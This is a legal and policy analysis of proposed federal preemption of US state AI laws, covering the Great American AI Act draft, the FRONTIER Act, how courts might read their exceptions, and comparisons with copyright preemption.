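#### Enforcement and emergency powers

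States could still help enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general who opts in would receive developers' incident reports and audits, and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If the federal Attorney General then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on that ground. The sponsors probably had in mind an episode in June, when the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic responded by suspending access for all customers. Section 8 would make these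 orders the exclusive method only for federal officials, so it would not by itself stop a state from acting.

One provision outside Section 9 would displace state law directly. Licensed organisations that assess the largest developers would be immune from state and federal claims over catastrophic harm from the models they assessed. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Someone injured in such a disaster could not sue the assessor for negligence under state law, but might still be able to sue the developer.

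### The proposals compared

| Proposal | State laws displaced | What states would keep | Duration | Federal duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Enforcement of laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Generally applicable laws and laws that make AI easier to use | Ten years, later cut to five | Almost none |
| Executive order (December 2025) | None directly; the government can sue or withhold some funds | Every law that a court does not strike down | Until a president revokes it | No frontier safety duties |
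| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | Rules on deployment and use, generally applicable laws, common-law remedies | Three years | Safety plans, model reports, incident reports, audits |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting | Generally applicable laws, rules for users and deployers, protection of minors, state procurement | No end date | Similar duties that increase with a developer's size, plus federal emergency orders |

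### The case for uniform rules

In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the United States to fall behind China. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, made a similar argument for the FRONTIER Act, praising its uniform standards on transparency and safety. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan wrote that the question was whether Congress would build a clear national framework, not whether AI would be governed. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Tech Policy Press) reports that two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information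 Technology Industry Council, backed the June draft.

This argument is strongest for rules on development. A company usually trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so one state's rule on training can determine what people in all the others receive. Sirius XM had a similar problem with its national broadcasts, which it could not vary from state to state. The argument is weaker for rules on deployment, since a company can often change how its product works for users in a particular state. But the Cato Institute thinks even deployment rules can spread, because companies often find it simpler to follow one large state's law everywhere.

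State frontier safety laws still differ little. Bullock calls the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially identical", and the June draft copied parts of California's almost word for word. Developers face different reporting deadlines and penalties, but these are modest burdens for companies that spend billions of dollars on AI. The need for uniformity therefore depends mainly on what states might pass next.

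Bullock makes a stronger argument for federal involvement, based on capacity. He expects that advanced AI may soon require complicated national security regulation that only the federal government has the staff, expertise and authority to carry out. Building that capacity would take years, so he wants Congress to begin now. This is a reason to create federal duties, but Congress could create them without displacing state law.

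### The case for state safeguards

State officials in both Republican and Democratic strongholds have opposed preemption. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general objected to a federal ban on state AI laws, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state leaders feared the June draft would keep them from limiting AI's worst effects. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, also criticised the draft's preemption clause.

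Some Democrats in Congress thought the June draft offered too little in return. Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, who lead the House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, declined to support it. They wrote in their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock replied that no other bill before Congress did more about the risks of frontier AI.

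Bullock nevertheless concluded that the June draft would do more harm than good as written. He worried less about the laws it would displace immediately than about the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. The first state laws were meant as a foundation for later ones, and he expected legislatures to go further as AI becomes more capable and its dangers harder to deny. States have also found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. If Congress took away their power to do so and then failed to update its own rules, the country could be left with a system designed for the models of 2026.

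The three-year sunset addressed part of this objection, because Congress would have had to renew the ban or let it expire. Trahan's office gave that as the reason for the sunset. But three years is a long time in AI. California's SB 53 had been in force for only about five months when the draft came out.

Bullock said he could accept preemption that replaced state laws on catastrophic risk with equivalent federal rules. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. It leaves states free to regulate most other aspects of AI, and its explicit exception for minors answers an objection from child safety groups. But losing the sunset makes his concern about outdated rules more serious for the three subjects the Act covers. States could regain their power over those subjects only if Congress passed another law or a court read the clause narrowly.

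### After the midterm elections

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that month that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of other bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. In September the press also reported on a new Senate draft, and in November on House plans that would keep stronger state laws in force.

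Those House plans would reverse the approach of the FRONTIER Act by setting a federal minimum that states could add to. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, and developers operating there would have to meet it. Companies would gain less from such a law because differences between states would remain. States would lose little or nothing, and residents of states without AI laws would gain some protection.

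Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won control of both chambers in November. Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors come from both parties, so they could reintroduce it in the new Congress. They would probably have to offer more to Democrats who want to protect state laws, and the bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any approach imposing strict requirements on companies.

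## Where would an AI statute leave gaps, and how might courts narrow them?

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would leave its largest gaps where its exceptions overlap with its ban. Section 121 would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models. But a rule on selling chatbots, a general law against discrimination or a jury's verdict in an injury case can lead a company to train its model differently, and the draft appears to preserve all three. The FRONTIER Act has since replaced Section 121 with a narrower clause, but the June text is more useful here because it covers development as a whole. No court has interpreted either text, so any prediction is an inference from the wording and from decisions on other statutes.

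### Where development ends and deployment begins

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) defines deploying a model as making it "available for use, copying, or combination with other software". States could not specifically regulate development, which covers what a developer does with the model before deployment. States could regulate activities "upon or after" deployment, including distributing, offering or using a product built on the model. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the boundary between development and deployment among its open questions.

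The definition in Section 121 does not specify who must have access to the model or for what purpose. A separate definition in Section 101, written for the draft's federal safety duties, counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it, and excludes access for building or assessing the model. Suppose a company lets its own engineers use a new model for six months before releasing it. A state could argue that deployment began on the first day, so it may regulate how the company uses the model internally. The company would reply that deployment ordinarily means release. But courts usually assume that different wording within a statute has a different meaning.

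Models also change after their release. Suppose a company releases a chatbot in January and retrains it in March because a state law requires safer answers. The retraining happens after the January model's deployment, so the exception seems to protect the state law. But under the draft, anyone who fine-tunes an existing model is the developer of the resulting one, so the retraining also counts as developing the March model. The exception begins "Nothing in this section preempts", which suggests that it prevails when both provisions apply. But if it always did, a state could regulate most training because the company had started from a model already on the market. A court would probably try to avoid that result.

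Judges would also have to decide whether to look at a state law's words or its effects. Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which covers any law connected to the subject, but broader than the wording of the CAN-SPAM Act, a federal statute on commercial email, which displaces only state laws that "expressly" regulate the subject.

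Bullock expects courts to look at a state law's effects, and relies mainly on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). A federal statute barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California banned the sale of certain pig meat instead. The Supreme Court held that the federal statute displaced the ban because it worked as "a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, it reasoned, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in some other way. By the same reasoning, a state could not escape Section 121 by banning the sale of models trained in a way it disapproved of.

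The comparison has limits. Bullock accepts that the meat statute's clause was broader, and Section 121 expressly preserves state laws on "distribution" and "offering". That exception would protect very little if every sales rule that affected training counted as a rule on development. The draft's findings also say its purpose is to displace state rules "specifically targeting" development, which suggests that a law's side effects on development should not be enough for preemption.

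Bullock's own test is a workable compromise. He thinks a law is at risk of preemption if its main function is to regulate development, or if a company can realistically comply only by changing how it develops models. Some cases would then depend on engineering evidence, and the answer could change as companies find new ways to control a finished model.

### What "generally applicable" could mean

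Section 121 also preserves any state law "of general applicability", without defining the phrase. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (Bullock, 2025), an analysis for the legal research group Institute for Law & AI, found little agreement among experts about what it means. At a minimum, a generally applicable law does not single out AI. California's SB 53 would therefore probably not qualify, since it imposes duties specifically on AI companies.

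Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 is harder to classify. It protects musicians from unauthorised commercial use of their voices and prohibits reproducing a voice by any technological means, but the legislature clearly acted because AI had made voices easier to imitate. Bullock also asks about older laws that were not written with AI in mind but burden it more than other technologies. The Institute found some cases on "generally applicable" in other preemption disputes, but none that helped much with AI. Bullock expects extensive litigation if Congress uses the phrase, and thinks courts will probably reach different conclusions.

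His examples suggest that whether a law is generally applicable could depend on its wording, its purpose or whom it burdens. Suppose a state forbids any business to use residents' medical records to build a commercial product without their consent. The law does not mention AI, but legislators passed it after hospitals sold records to AI companies, and it affects almost no one else. A judge who considers only the wording would find the law generally applicable, but one who considers why the legislature passed it or whom it burdens might not.

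A test based on wording is the easiest to apply, but legislators could evade it by describing the technology without using the term "artificial intelligence". A test based on purpose would cover such a bill, but a judge would have to decide why a legislature voted as it did. It could also penalise a state for responding to a new problem with a neutral rule. The burden test is the least predictable, because an old privacy law could stop being generally applicable once AI companies became the main users of personal data. Courts would probably start with the wording and make an exception for obvious evasion, since "generally applicable" most naturally describes whom a law covers.

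The 2025 moratorium was more specific. It preserved a requirement under a generally applicable law only if the state imposed it "in the same manner" on other systems with "comparable functions". The June draft dropped that condition. The FRONTIER Act adds that a generally applicable law must not "target artificial intelligence developers", but a judge could still decide that a law does so based on either its wording or its purpose.

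The phrase "generally applicable" would matter less under the June draft than under the moratorium, which also covered AI systems and their use. The ELVIS Act, for instance, mostly concerns what people do with a voice, so the draft's exception for deployment and use would probably protect it from preemption even if it were not generally applicable.

### Whether a lawsuit can "regulate" development

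Opponents of the moratorium argued in 2025 that it would end lawsuits as well as regulation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* argues that "regulating" includes common-law and product liability claims. Under that reading, the family of a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car could not have sued the developer under state law.

The paper, which is unsigned and posted on the committee's website, probably came from the office of Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat. Her name heads a related paper on the site, *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. The unsigned paper does not represent the committee's majority, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, supported the moratorium.

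The paper attributes its reading of "regulating" to the Supreme Court but cites no case. The best support is probably Justice Stevens's opinion in *Cipollone*, but he was interpreting the word "requirement", whereas the moratorium applied to a "law or regulation regulating" AI. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously held that "a law or regulation" in the federal boat safety statute did not include common-law claims. If "law" had included judge-made rules, it would also have included regulations, and Congress would not have needed to add "or regulation".

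The moratorium's exceptions are also evidence against the paper's reading. They mentioned "civil liability" and preserved requirements under generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable systems. The paper replies that no comparable systems exist, because AI usually replaces a person rather than another machine, and because the moratorium defined AI so broadly that it covered nearly all modern software. This reply is persuasive for chatbots, whose nearest equivalent is a human companion, but less persuasive for cars and medical equipment, where older machines do similar work.

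The paper had more support than it claimed because of a drafting problem. The drafters joined the exceptions with "and", so on a literal reading a state law had to meet every condition, including that its main purpose was to make AI easier to adopt. Ordinary negligence law has no such purpose. But a court would probably have rejected that reading because it would have left the exception for generally applicable laws with almost nothing to protect.

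The June draft largely answers the paper's objection by preserving "any remedy existing under the common law". Its ban also uses the words "law or regulation", as the boat statute did. But "existing" could mean available when Congress passes the Act or available when someone sues. On the first reading, the exception might not protect a claim that a state court first recognised in 2028. Fahringer found a similar ambiguity in the original Section 301(c).

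A developer could also rely on the word "remedy" to argue that Congress preserved damages, which are a remedy, but not the duty to train a model carefully. That argument is weak because nobody can recover damages without showing that the defendant broke some duty. It also conflicts with the view of the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, which expected product liability claims to survive.

### Who would raise preemption, and in which court

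A company that believes federal law preempts a state AI law can sue the official who enforces it and ask a federal court to block the law, or wait to be sued and raise preemption as a defence. This defence does not ordinarily let the company move the case out of state court, but private disputes between citizens of different states can usually go to federal court anyway. The Justice Department could also challenge state laws through the task force that President Trump ordered in December 2025.

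The choice of court matters because state and federal judges can read the same federal statute differently until the Supreme Court settles the question, as they did over internet hosts and old recordings. Companies would probably prefer to challenge state statutes early in federal court, while injured people would often prefer a state court and a local jury.

### California's training-data law

Trahan's office listed AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, among the laws the draft would displace, and Bullock is almost certain that it would be displaced. A developer arguing for preemption would first point out that the law applies only to developers and concerns how they built their models.

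California's best reply is that its law leaves companies free to use whatever data they like. The draft's definition of development covers training and safety decisions before release but does not mention disclosing them to the public. The state could add that a summary is information about a product on offer, like an ingredients label, and that Section 121 preserves laws on "offering" products.

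This argument fits the text fairly well. But if a duty to disclose is not a rule on development, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and much of Illinois's SB 315 might also survive, because they work by making developers publish information. Displacing those laws was one of the draft's main purposes, so a judge would probably hold that Section 121 displaces AB 2013.

An AI company or a trade association would likely bring the challenge. It would probably sue California's attorney general in federal court there, and the Ninth Circuit would hear any appeal.

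California could still sue a company under its general law against deceptive business practices if the company falsely claimed that it had trained its model only on licensed books. That law applies to every trade, and the duty not to lie is not specific to AI. But the state could not use that law to make a company that had stayed silent disclose anything.

### A companion-chatbot law

The state law discussed earlier would require companies to stop their companion chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. Bullock describes child-safety laws for chatbots, including Idaho's, as regulating deployers or "operators". Under his test, that label would not help the state if companies could realistically comply only by retraining the model, just as calling a slaughterhouse rule a sales ban did not help California.

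The state would point out that the law applies to a service the public is already using. A company may be able to comply without changing the model. It could check users' ages, block certain conversations with a filter that is part of the service but not the model, or direct a child in distress to a crisis line. The draft supports this distinction because it defines an AI model as a set of learned numerical values but separately preserves laws on any "system, product, or service" that incorporates one.

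The sponsors' public statements also help the state. In the announcement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Houchin said that the bill preserved "the ability of states and parents to protect children". Courts give less weight to one member's statement than to a statute's text, but hers would make it awkward for a developer to argue that Congress meant the opposite.

The result may depend on what each provision requires. A court could uphold a state's rules on age checks and crisis lines, which concern how a company offers its chatbot, but hold that federal law preempts a clause requiring companies to remove certain material from training data. A ban on harmful answers would be a closer case. The state would probably win if it could show that filters worked reasonably well, but would have a weaker case if only retraining worked.

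A chatbot company could challenge a state's AI law in federal court as soon as it passed. If the state's attorney general first sued the company in state court, state judges would probably decide the preemption defence, and only the U.S. Supreme Court could review their reading of the federal statute. The FRONTIER Act would remove much of this uncertainty, because it expressly lets states protect minors from AI.

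### A law against biased hiring software

Many states prohibit employers from discriminating by race or sex, whatever method they use to choose staff. Section 121 would almost certainly preserve these laws, because they are generally applicable and an employer that screens applicants with AI is using a model rather than developing one. Federal discrimination law would also still apply, since the draft displaces only state and local rules.

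Suppose a state passes a law about AI in hiring. One section prohibits employers from using software that discriminates, and another prohibits vendors from selling the software unless they have tested it for bias. The first section concerns use, so the exception for deployment should protect it even though the law names AI. The second is more vulnerable to preemption, because testing a model before its release looks like development. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that some state laws already require documents or risk assessments before the release of systems for use in employment.

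A vendor would rely on *Harris* and argue that the condition on sale is in effect a command about how to build and test a model. The state would answer that Congress expressly let it regulate distribution, and that this must include setting some conditions on sale. It could also argue that the vendor is testing a finished hiring product, not the underlying model. This second argument is good if the vendor bought access to another company's model and never adjusted it, because the vendor is then not a developer under the draft. But if the vendor fine-tuned the model on an employer's past hiring decisions, it became the developer of the new version, and the test would probably fall within the ban.

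An employer could therefore buy two hiring tools that worked equally badly, and the state's testing rule might apply to only one. Vendors might even have a reason to fine-tune their models, because fine-tuning would give them a preemption defence that a vendor using someone else's model would lack.

Suppose a rejected applicant sues a software vendor under a state's general discrimination law and shows that the software learned to prefer men from old hiring records. A court order to stop the discrimination might leave the vendor no practical choice except to retrain the software. That would affect development as much as an AI-specific law would, but the exception for generally applicable laws should save the claim from preemption. Whether the discrimination law covers software vendors or only employers would be a question of state law.

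The vendor would have more reason than the employer to raise preemption, because the employer does not usually train AI models. Applicants often combine state and federal discrimination claims, so a federal trial court would probably hear both. A vendor would also probably go to federal court to challenge a testing rule before it took effect.

### A death after conversations with a chatbot

In October 2024 Megan Garcia filed suit in federal court in Orlando, Florida, against the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets people talk with chatbots that play characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February. Her complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, as summarised in the Senate Commerce Committee paper, alleged that he had talked with one of the chatbots for weeks. It also alleged that the chatbot asked whether he had been considering suicide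 and, when he expressed a doubt, told him this was not a good reason to hold back.

Those allegations concern what a chatbot told a user after its release. If Section 121 were in force and another child's parents sued over a similar death, they could allege that the company had offered the chatbot to children without adequate safeguards, which is a claim about deployment. They might also allege that the company had trained the model on dangerous conversations and failed to test it properly, which is a claim about development.

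The developer would argue that a verdict on the second allegation regulates development specifically, because the jury would be deciding how the company should have trained this particular model. It would cite *Riegel* for the principle that a jury's verdict can have the same effect as a regulation. A company that loses such a case will change its training, and other developers will probably follow. Juries in different states could also disagree about what careful training requires, while the draft's findings call for "uniform Federal oversight".

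The parents have the better argument under the draft's wording. They would rely on a duty of care that applies to makers of cars, toys and medicines as well as AI models. The draft preserves generally applicable laws and common-law remedies, and its ban omits the word "requirement", on which *Riegel* depended. The FDA had also approved the catheter in *Riegel*, while the chatbot would have had no agency's approval.

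The parents would need the exception for general laws as well as the one for common-law remedies. Older common law generally did not let anyone sue over a person's death, so states created that right by statute. A developer could therefore argue that a wrongful-death claim is not a common-law remedy. Wrongful-death statutes are still generally applicable, because they cover deaths from every cause. But a savings clause limited to common-law remedies could miss claims that most people would expect it to protect.

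Express preemption would therefore probably fail. The parents' claim would be much weaker if they relied on a new state statute making AI developers liable for defective training. That statute would impose the same duty as ordinary negligence law, but it would single out AI development, and Section 121 would displace it.

The company would raise preemption as a defence. If the parents sued in a federal court in Florida, as Garcia did, the trial judge would decide whether federal law preempted their claims, subject to appeal to the Eleventh Circuit. The judge would also have to apply Florida's law on negligence and defective products. If that law was unsettled, the Eleventh Circuit could certify the question to the Florida Supreme Court, as it did when Flo & Eddie sued Sirius XM.

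A suit over how a business uses AI would be easier to preserve. In 2023, for example, the estates of Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff filed a proposed class action alleging that UnitedHealth had used AI to deny claims wrongly and override doctors' recommendations. The suit concerns the insurer's use of the system rather than its training by a developer.

### Three ways a preserved claim could shrink

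#### Express preemption

A court could decide that Section 121's ban covers part of a claim. A judge in a chatbot case could sort the claims by the duty behind each one, as Justice Stevens did in *Cipollone*, and reject a claim that the company chose the wrong training data while allowing claims that it failed to warn parents or lied about the product's safety. This is unlikely while the draft's exceptions remain this broad, but a narrower reading of "existing" or "general applicability" would make it easier.

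Lawyers would adapt to such a ruling by writing complaints about warnings, age checks and advertising, and avoiding any mention of training. Reddit made a similar choice when it sued Anthropic without alleging copyright infringement. Some families would still recover damages, but not those who could prove only that the company had trained the model badly.

#### Conflict preemption despite a savings clause

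*Geier* shows that a savings clause does not necessarily prevent a court from finding a conflict with federal law. The exceptions in the June draft begin "Nothing in this section", so they limit the preemptive effect of Section 121 but do not expressly limit Sections 111 and 112, which contain the federal rules on safety plans and audits. A state law that falls within an exception could therefore still be challenged as conflicting with those rules.

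Under Section 112, federally licensed auditors would assess whether a large developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. After a disaster, a developer with a favourable audit could argue that a jury should not weigh those benefits and risks differently. Trahan's office confirms that Section 112 would give the auditors immunity from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. The exception for common-law remedies would not help victims sue the auditors, because that immunity is not in Section 121.

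The conflict argument is weak in a case like Garcia's. The audits would cover only catastrophic risks, for which the draft sets the same thresholds of casualties and damage as the FRONTIER Act, so they would not decide whether a chatbot was safe for one vulnerable teenager. Even after a larger disaster, the developer's case would be weaker than Honda's in *Geier*, where the Department of Transportation had deliberately chosen to give manufacturers several options. A private auditor's opinion that a company's precautions are adequate does not show that the government wanted to stop states from requiring better ones.

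Later federal action could strengthen the argument for preemption. If an agency gained the power to approve models and decided that a particular safeguard would do more harm than good, a state verdict requiring that safeguard would contradict that decision. The sponsors could prevent much of this uncertainty by changing "this section" to "this Act" and stating whether compliance with federal safety rules is a defence to a state claim.

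#### State courts that decline to recognise a duty

A claim can also fail without federal preemption. State courts would have to decide whether a chatbot is a product for strict liability, and whether a developer owes a duty to a user who harms himself. Many courts have been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide. If a state's highest court decided that developers owed no such duty, Section 121's exceptions would not help the family, because they only preserve claims that state law recognizes.

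The Turtles lost in New York and Florida because both courts left the question of a performance right to the legislature. Judges could be equally reluctant to decide which data a company should use to train a model or how many tests are enough.

But deferring to the legislature would have a different effect under Section 121. In 2016, New York's legislature could still have tried to create a performance right. The June draft would bar state legislatures from passing laws specifically on AI training for three years, while leaving judges free to apply the common law. A court that deferred would therefore be leaving the matter to a body that could not enact the most direct solution. That gives state courts a reason to apply ordinary negligence principles to developers instead of deferring, although some judges might see the ban as a sign that Congress wanted fewer state duties.

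A state legislature could still regulate AI indirectly by amending its product liability law to cover all software, with or without AI. The amendment would probably count as generally applicable if courts looked only at its wording. A developer would object that the legislature's real target was AI training, and the case would then depend on the meaning of "generally applicable", which Congress had left undefined.

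## How far does the comparison between copyright and AI hold?

Writers on AI preemption usually take their precedents from fields such as aviation, telecommunications, car emissions and nuclear power. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (Thierer, 2025) is an exception. This statement to a House subcommittee, by a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, lists the Copyright Act of 1976 with the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as laws through which Congress shaped national policy on information technology. It does not discuss Section 301 or the pre-1972 recordings, so any closer comparison is an inference from the statutes and cases.

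### State AI laws that Section 301 may already displace

Section 301 could apply directly to a few state AI laws. Arkansas passed a law in 2025 on who owns the output of AI systems, and Iowa legislators proposed similar bills in 2026, which died in committee. Mayer Brown (2026) warns that Section 301 could preempt such laws, although their texts separate the state right from any federal copyright or patent. That disclaimer may not prevent preemption, because if owning a text means being able to stop others from copying it, the right is equivalent to copyright whatever the state calls it.

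It is unclear whether Section 301 covers AI output at all. Federal copyright requires a human author, so a state could argue that a story written entirely by a machine is not a "work of authorship" and falls outside the federal system. Someone who wants to copy the story would reply that Section 301 also stops states from protecting material that Congress left free, as the Second Circuit held about basketball scores.

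Section 301 has also complicated AB 412, a California bill on AI and copyright disclosure. The state's efforts could fail unless the bill's supporters find a way around Section 301, according to *Preemption cloud looms large over California copyright, AI disclosure bill* (Ritti, 2025).

### A national market and disputed words

Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) argue in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that differences between state laws justify preemption only if the industry serves a national market in which economies of scale outweigh the benefits of local choice. They think this is true of developing foundation models, the large models on which companies build many products, because a model costs a great deal to train and little to supply to each additional customer. Records were similarly expensive to produce and cheap to copy.

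The comparison is much weaker for uses of AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins give the example of software that evaluates mortgage applications, an area where states have traditional advantages as regulators. The House committee in 1976 saw no comparable local interest in copyright.

Section 301 and Section 121, the preemption clause in the June 2026 draft, also have a similar structure. Each has a broad rule and a list of state laws it preserves, and each depends on disputed wording. Judges have disagreed for decades about what "equivalent" means in Section 301, and commentators disagreed about Section 121 within weeks of its release.

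Bullock's analysis found the draft's preemption "sweeping" and often described the draft as covering "AI development". A reply on Substack, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, objects that the draft covers only the development of an AI *model*. Most state laws regulate the systems that companies build with models, such as chatbots and hiring tools. On this reading, Section 121 would leave most of Colorado's SB 189 in force, because most of the companies it regulates build decision-making software and not the model inside it. Idaho's chatbot law would also survive, because a company could comply by using filters, account settings and crisis referrals without changing the model.

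The reply is persuasive about Idaho and probably about much of SB 189. But its claim that only a few companies develop models is true only of the most expensive models, not of everything the draft covers. Fine-tuning also counts as development, and it is cheap enough for many ordinary software companies. The reply also accepts that Section 121 might displace parts of California's AB 2013 and some of the state's privacy regulations.

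Opponents of the draft draw a different conclusion from the same boundary. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that companies do all the core safety work during development, including fixing a biased or dangerous model. If so, states could still regulate the product, but not the stage at which a company can best make it safe. Section 301 moved nearly all of copyright in fixed works to the federal government, so it did not divide the subject in this way.

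### A closed class of recordings and a growing range of uses

The exception covered only recordings made before 15 February 1972, so Congress knew exactly which works it was leaving to the states. AI has no such limit. New York University's Center on Tech Policy, cited by Fu and Phillips-Robins, counted 107 state laws directly about AI passed by 41 states in 2024. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated child abuse material or other sexual images made without consent, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure.

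Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, uses the history of electricity regulation to show why an early division of powers is likely to fail. When American homes began using electric power in the 1880s, generators had to be within a few miles of their customers, and cities did most of the regulating. Alternating current later carried power much farther. Starting in 1907, states took over as the main regulators, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal agency control of interstate wholesale sales. Bullock argues that nobody could have planned that division five or ten years after the technology appeared.

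The pre-1972 recordings partly support his argument. Congress knew which recordings it was exempting in 1976 but not how people would use them. Satellite radio and streaming later made the performance right valuable, and the internet made it matter whether federal safe harbours applied. Since forty years of new technology unsettled even an exception for a fixed set of recordings, an exception for AI "use" will probably be harder to manage.

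### Property rights and public duties

State copyright gave owners a right they could sell or license, so Sirius XM could settle with the record companies and keep playing their music. Most state AI laws impose duties that a company cannot pay to avoid, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident, and a public official usually enforces them.

This difference makes preemption easier for Congress in one respect. In 2018 it had to consider whether shortening state protection for recordings would take private property without compensation. Ending a state's power to demand safety reports takes nothing from a private owner. Preemption could, however, take something from a person already injured by a chatbot, because a claim for damages can itself be worth money.

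The difference also changes the effect of a federal law that removes a state rule and puts nothing in its place. Ending the copyright in a recording frees the public to copy it, while ending a safety duty frees companies and may expose the public to more risk. Justice Marshall's argument in *Goldstein* that material should be free unless Congress protects it therefore does not easily apply to AI safety.

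Some state AI laws, like copyright, deal with ownership or similar rights. Tennessee's ELVIS Act gives musicians control over commercial uses of their voices, which is close to a property right, and the Arkansas law on AI output is expressly about ownership.

### What Congress offered in exchange

In 1976 Congress replaced state copyright with a complete federal system of rights, remedies and exceptions, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with almost nothing. Bullock points out that this lack of a substitute had a precedent in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which reduced federal and state regulation together. But that law covered only airlines' rates, routes and services, and left in place state rules on matters such as lost luggage and airport zoning. He found no earlier federal law that had displaced a category of state law as broad as AI regulation without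 a large federal scheme.

Fu and Phillips-Robins go further and read Supreme Court precedent as allowing preemption only through a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. That seems too strict, because the Court has read the Airline Deregulation Act as giving companies a federal right to be free of certain state controls.

The June draft falls between the moratorium and the 1976 Act. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states wrote that it would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections", according to Route Fifty. That is largely right about subjects such as training data and bias testing before release, but wrong about catastrophic risk, for which the draft includes audits and reporting duties. Bullock proposes that preemption should reach only as far as the accompanying federal policy, so a federal whistleblower law, for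 example, would displace only state AI whistleblower laws.

Section 301 itself did not follow that rule, since it ruled out a state performance right in newer recordings without creating a federal one. Congress could defend this as part of a balance it had struck across all of copyright law, but that defense is harder to make for a statute that regulates only a few AI risks.

A more complete federal system is possible. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The draft would resemble the 1976 Act more closely because a general federal duty would replace state duties.

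### Time limits that run in opposite directions

The original Section 301(c) set an end date for the states' power to protect the old recordings. If Congress had done nothing, that protection would have ended in 2067 and federal preemption would have become complete. The June draft instead sets an end date for the federal ban, so if Congress did nothing for three years, the states would get their powers back.

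Delay would therefore favour different people in each case. Record companies could wait because their state rights had decades to run, while archives had to persuade Congress to act. AI companies would have to persuade Congress under the June draft, but the states would have to do so under the FRONTIER Act, because its ban has no end date.

Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress can often correct a bad division of powers quickly. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food, and President Obama signed a federal law displacing it less than a month after it took effect. By contrast, Section 301's exception for old recordings lasted from 1978 to 2018. The difference in speed may be because Vermont's law imposed an immediate cost on a national industry, whereas much of the burden of the copyright exception fell on libraries, archives and older performers. If so, a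 sunset clause matters most for people who cannot easily get Congress's attention.

Three years is short compared with the Turtles litigation, which took eight. Suppose Section 121 became law on 1 July 2027 and a company challenged a state AI law the same day. If the case moved at the pace of the Turtles lawsuits, the main events would come at these dates:

| Event | Time after the first lawsuit | Equivalent date |
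|---|---|---|
| First trial ruling on the performance right | 13 months | August 2028 |
| *Section 121 expires* | *3 years* | *July 2030* |
| First ruling by a state's highest court | 40 months | November 2030 |
| Ninth Circuit's final ruling | 8 years | 2035 |

An AI case could move faster than the Turtles lawsuits, which concerned unsettled state law and made federal appeals courts wait for answers from state courts. Section 121 would raise a federal question that a federal judge could decide directly, perhaps by blocking the state law at the start of the case. Even so, by 2030 Congress would probably have several trial court rulings, few appeals court rulings and no Supreme Court decision.

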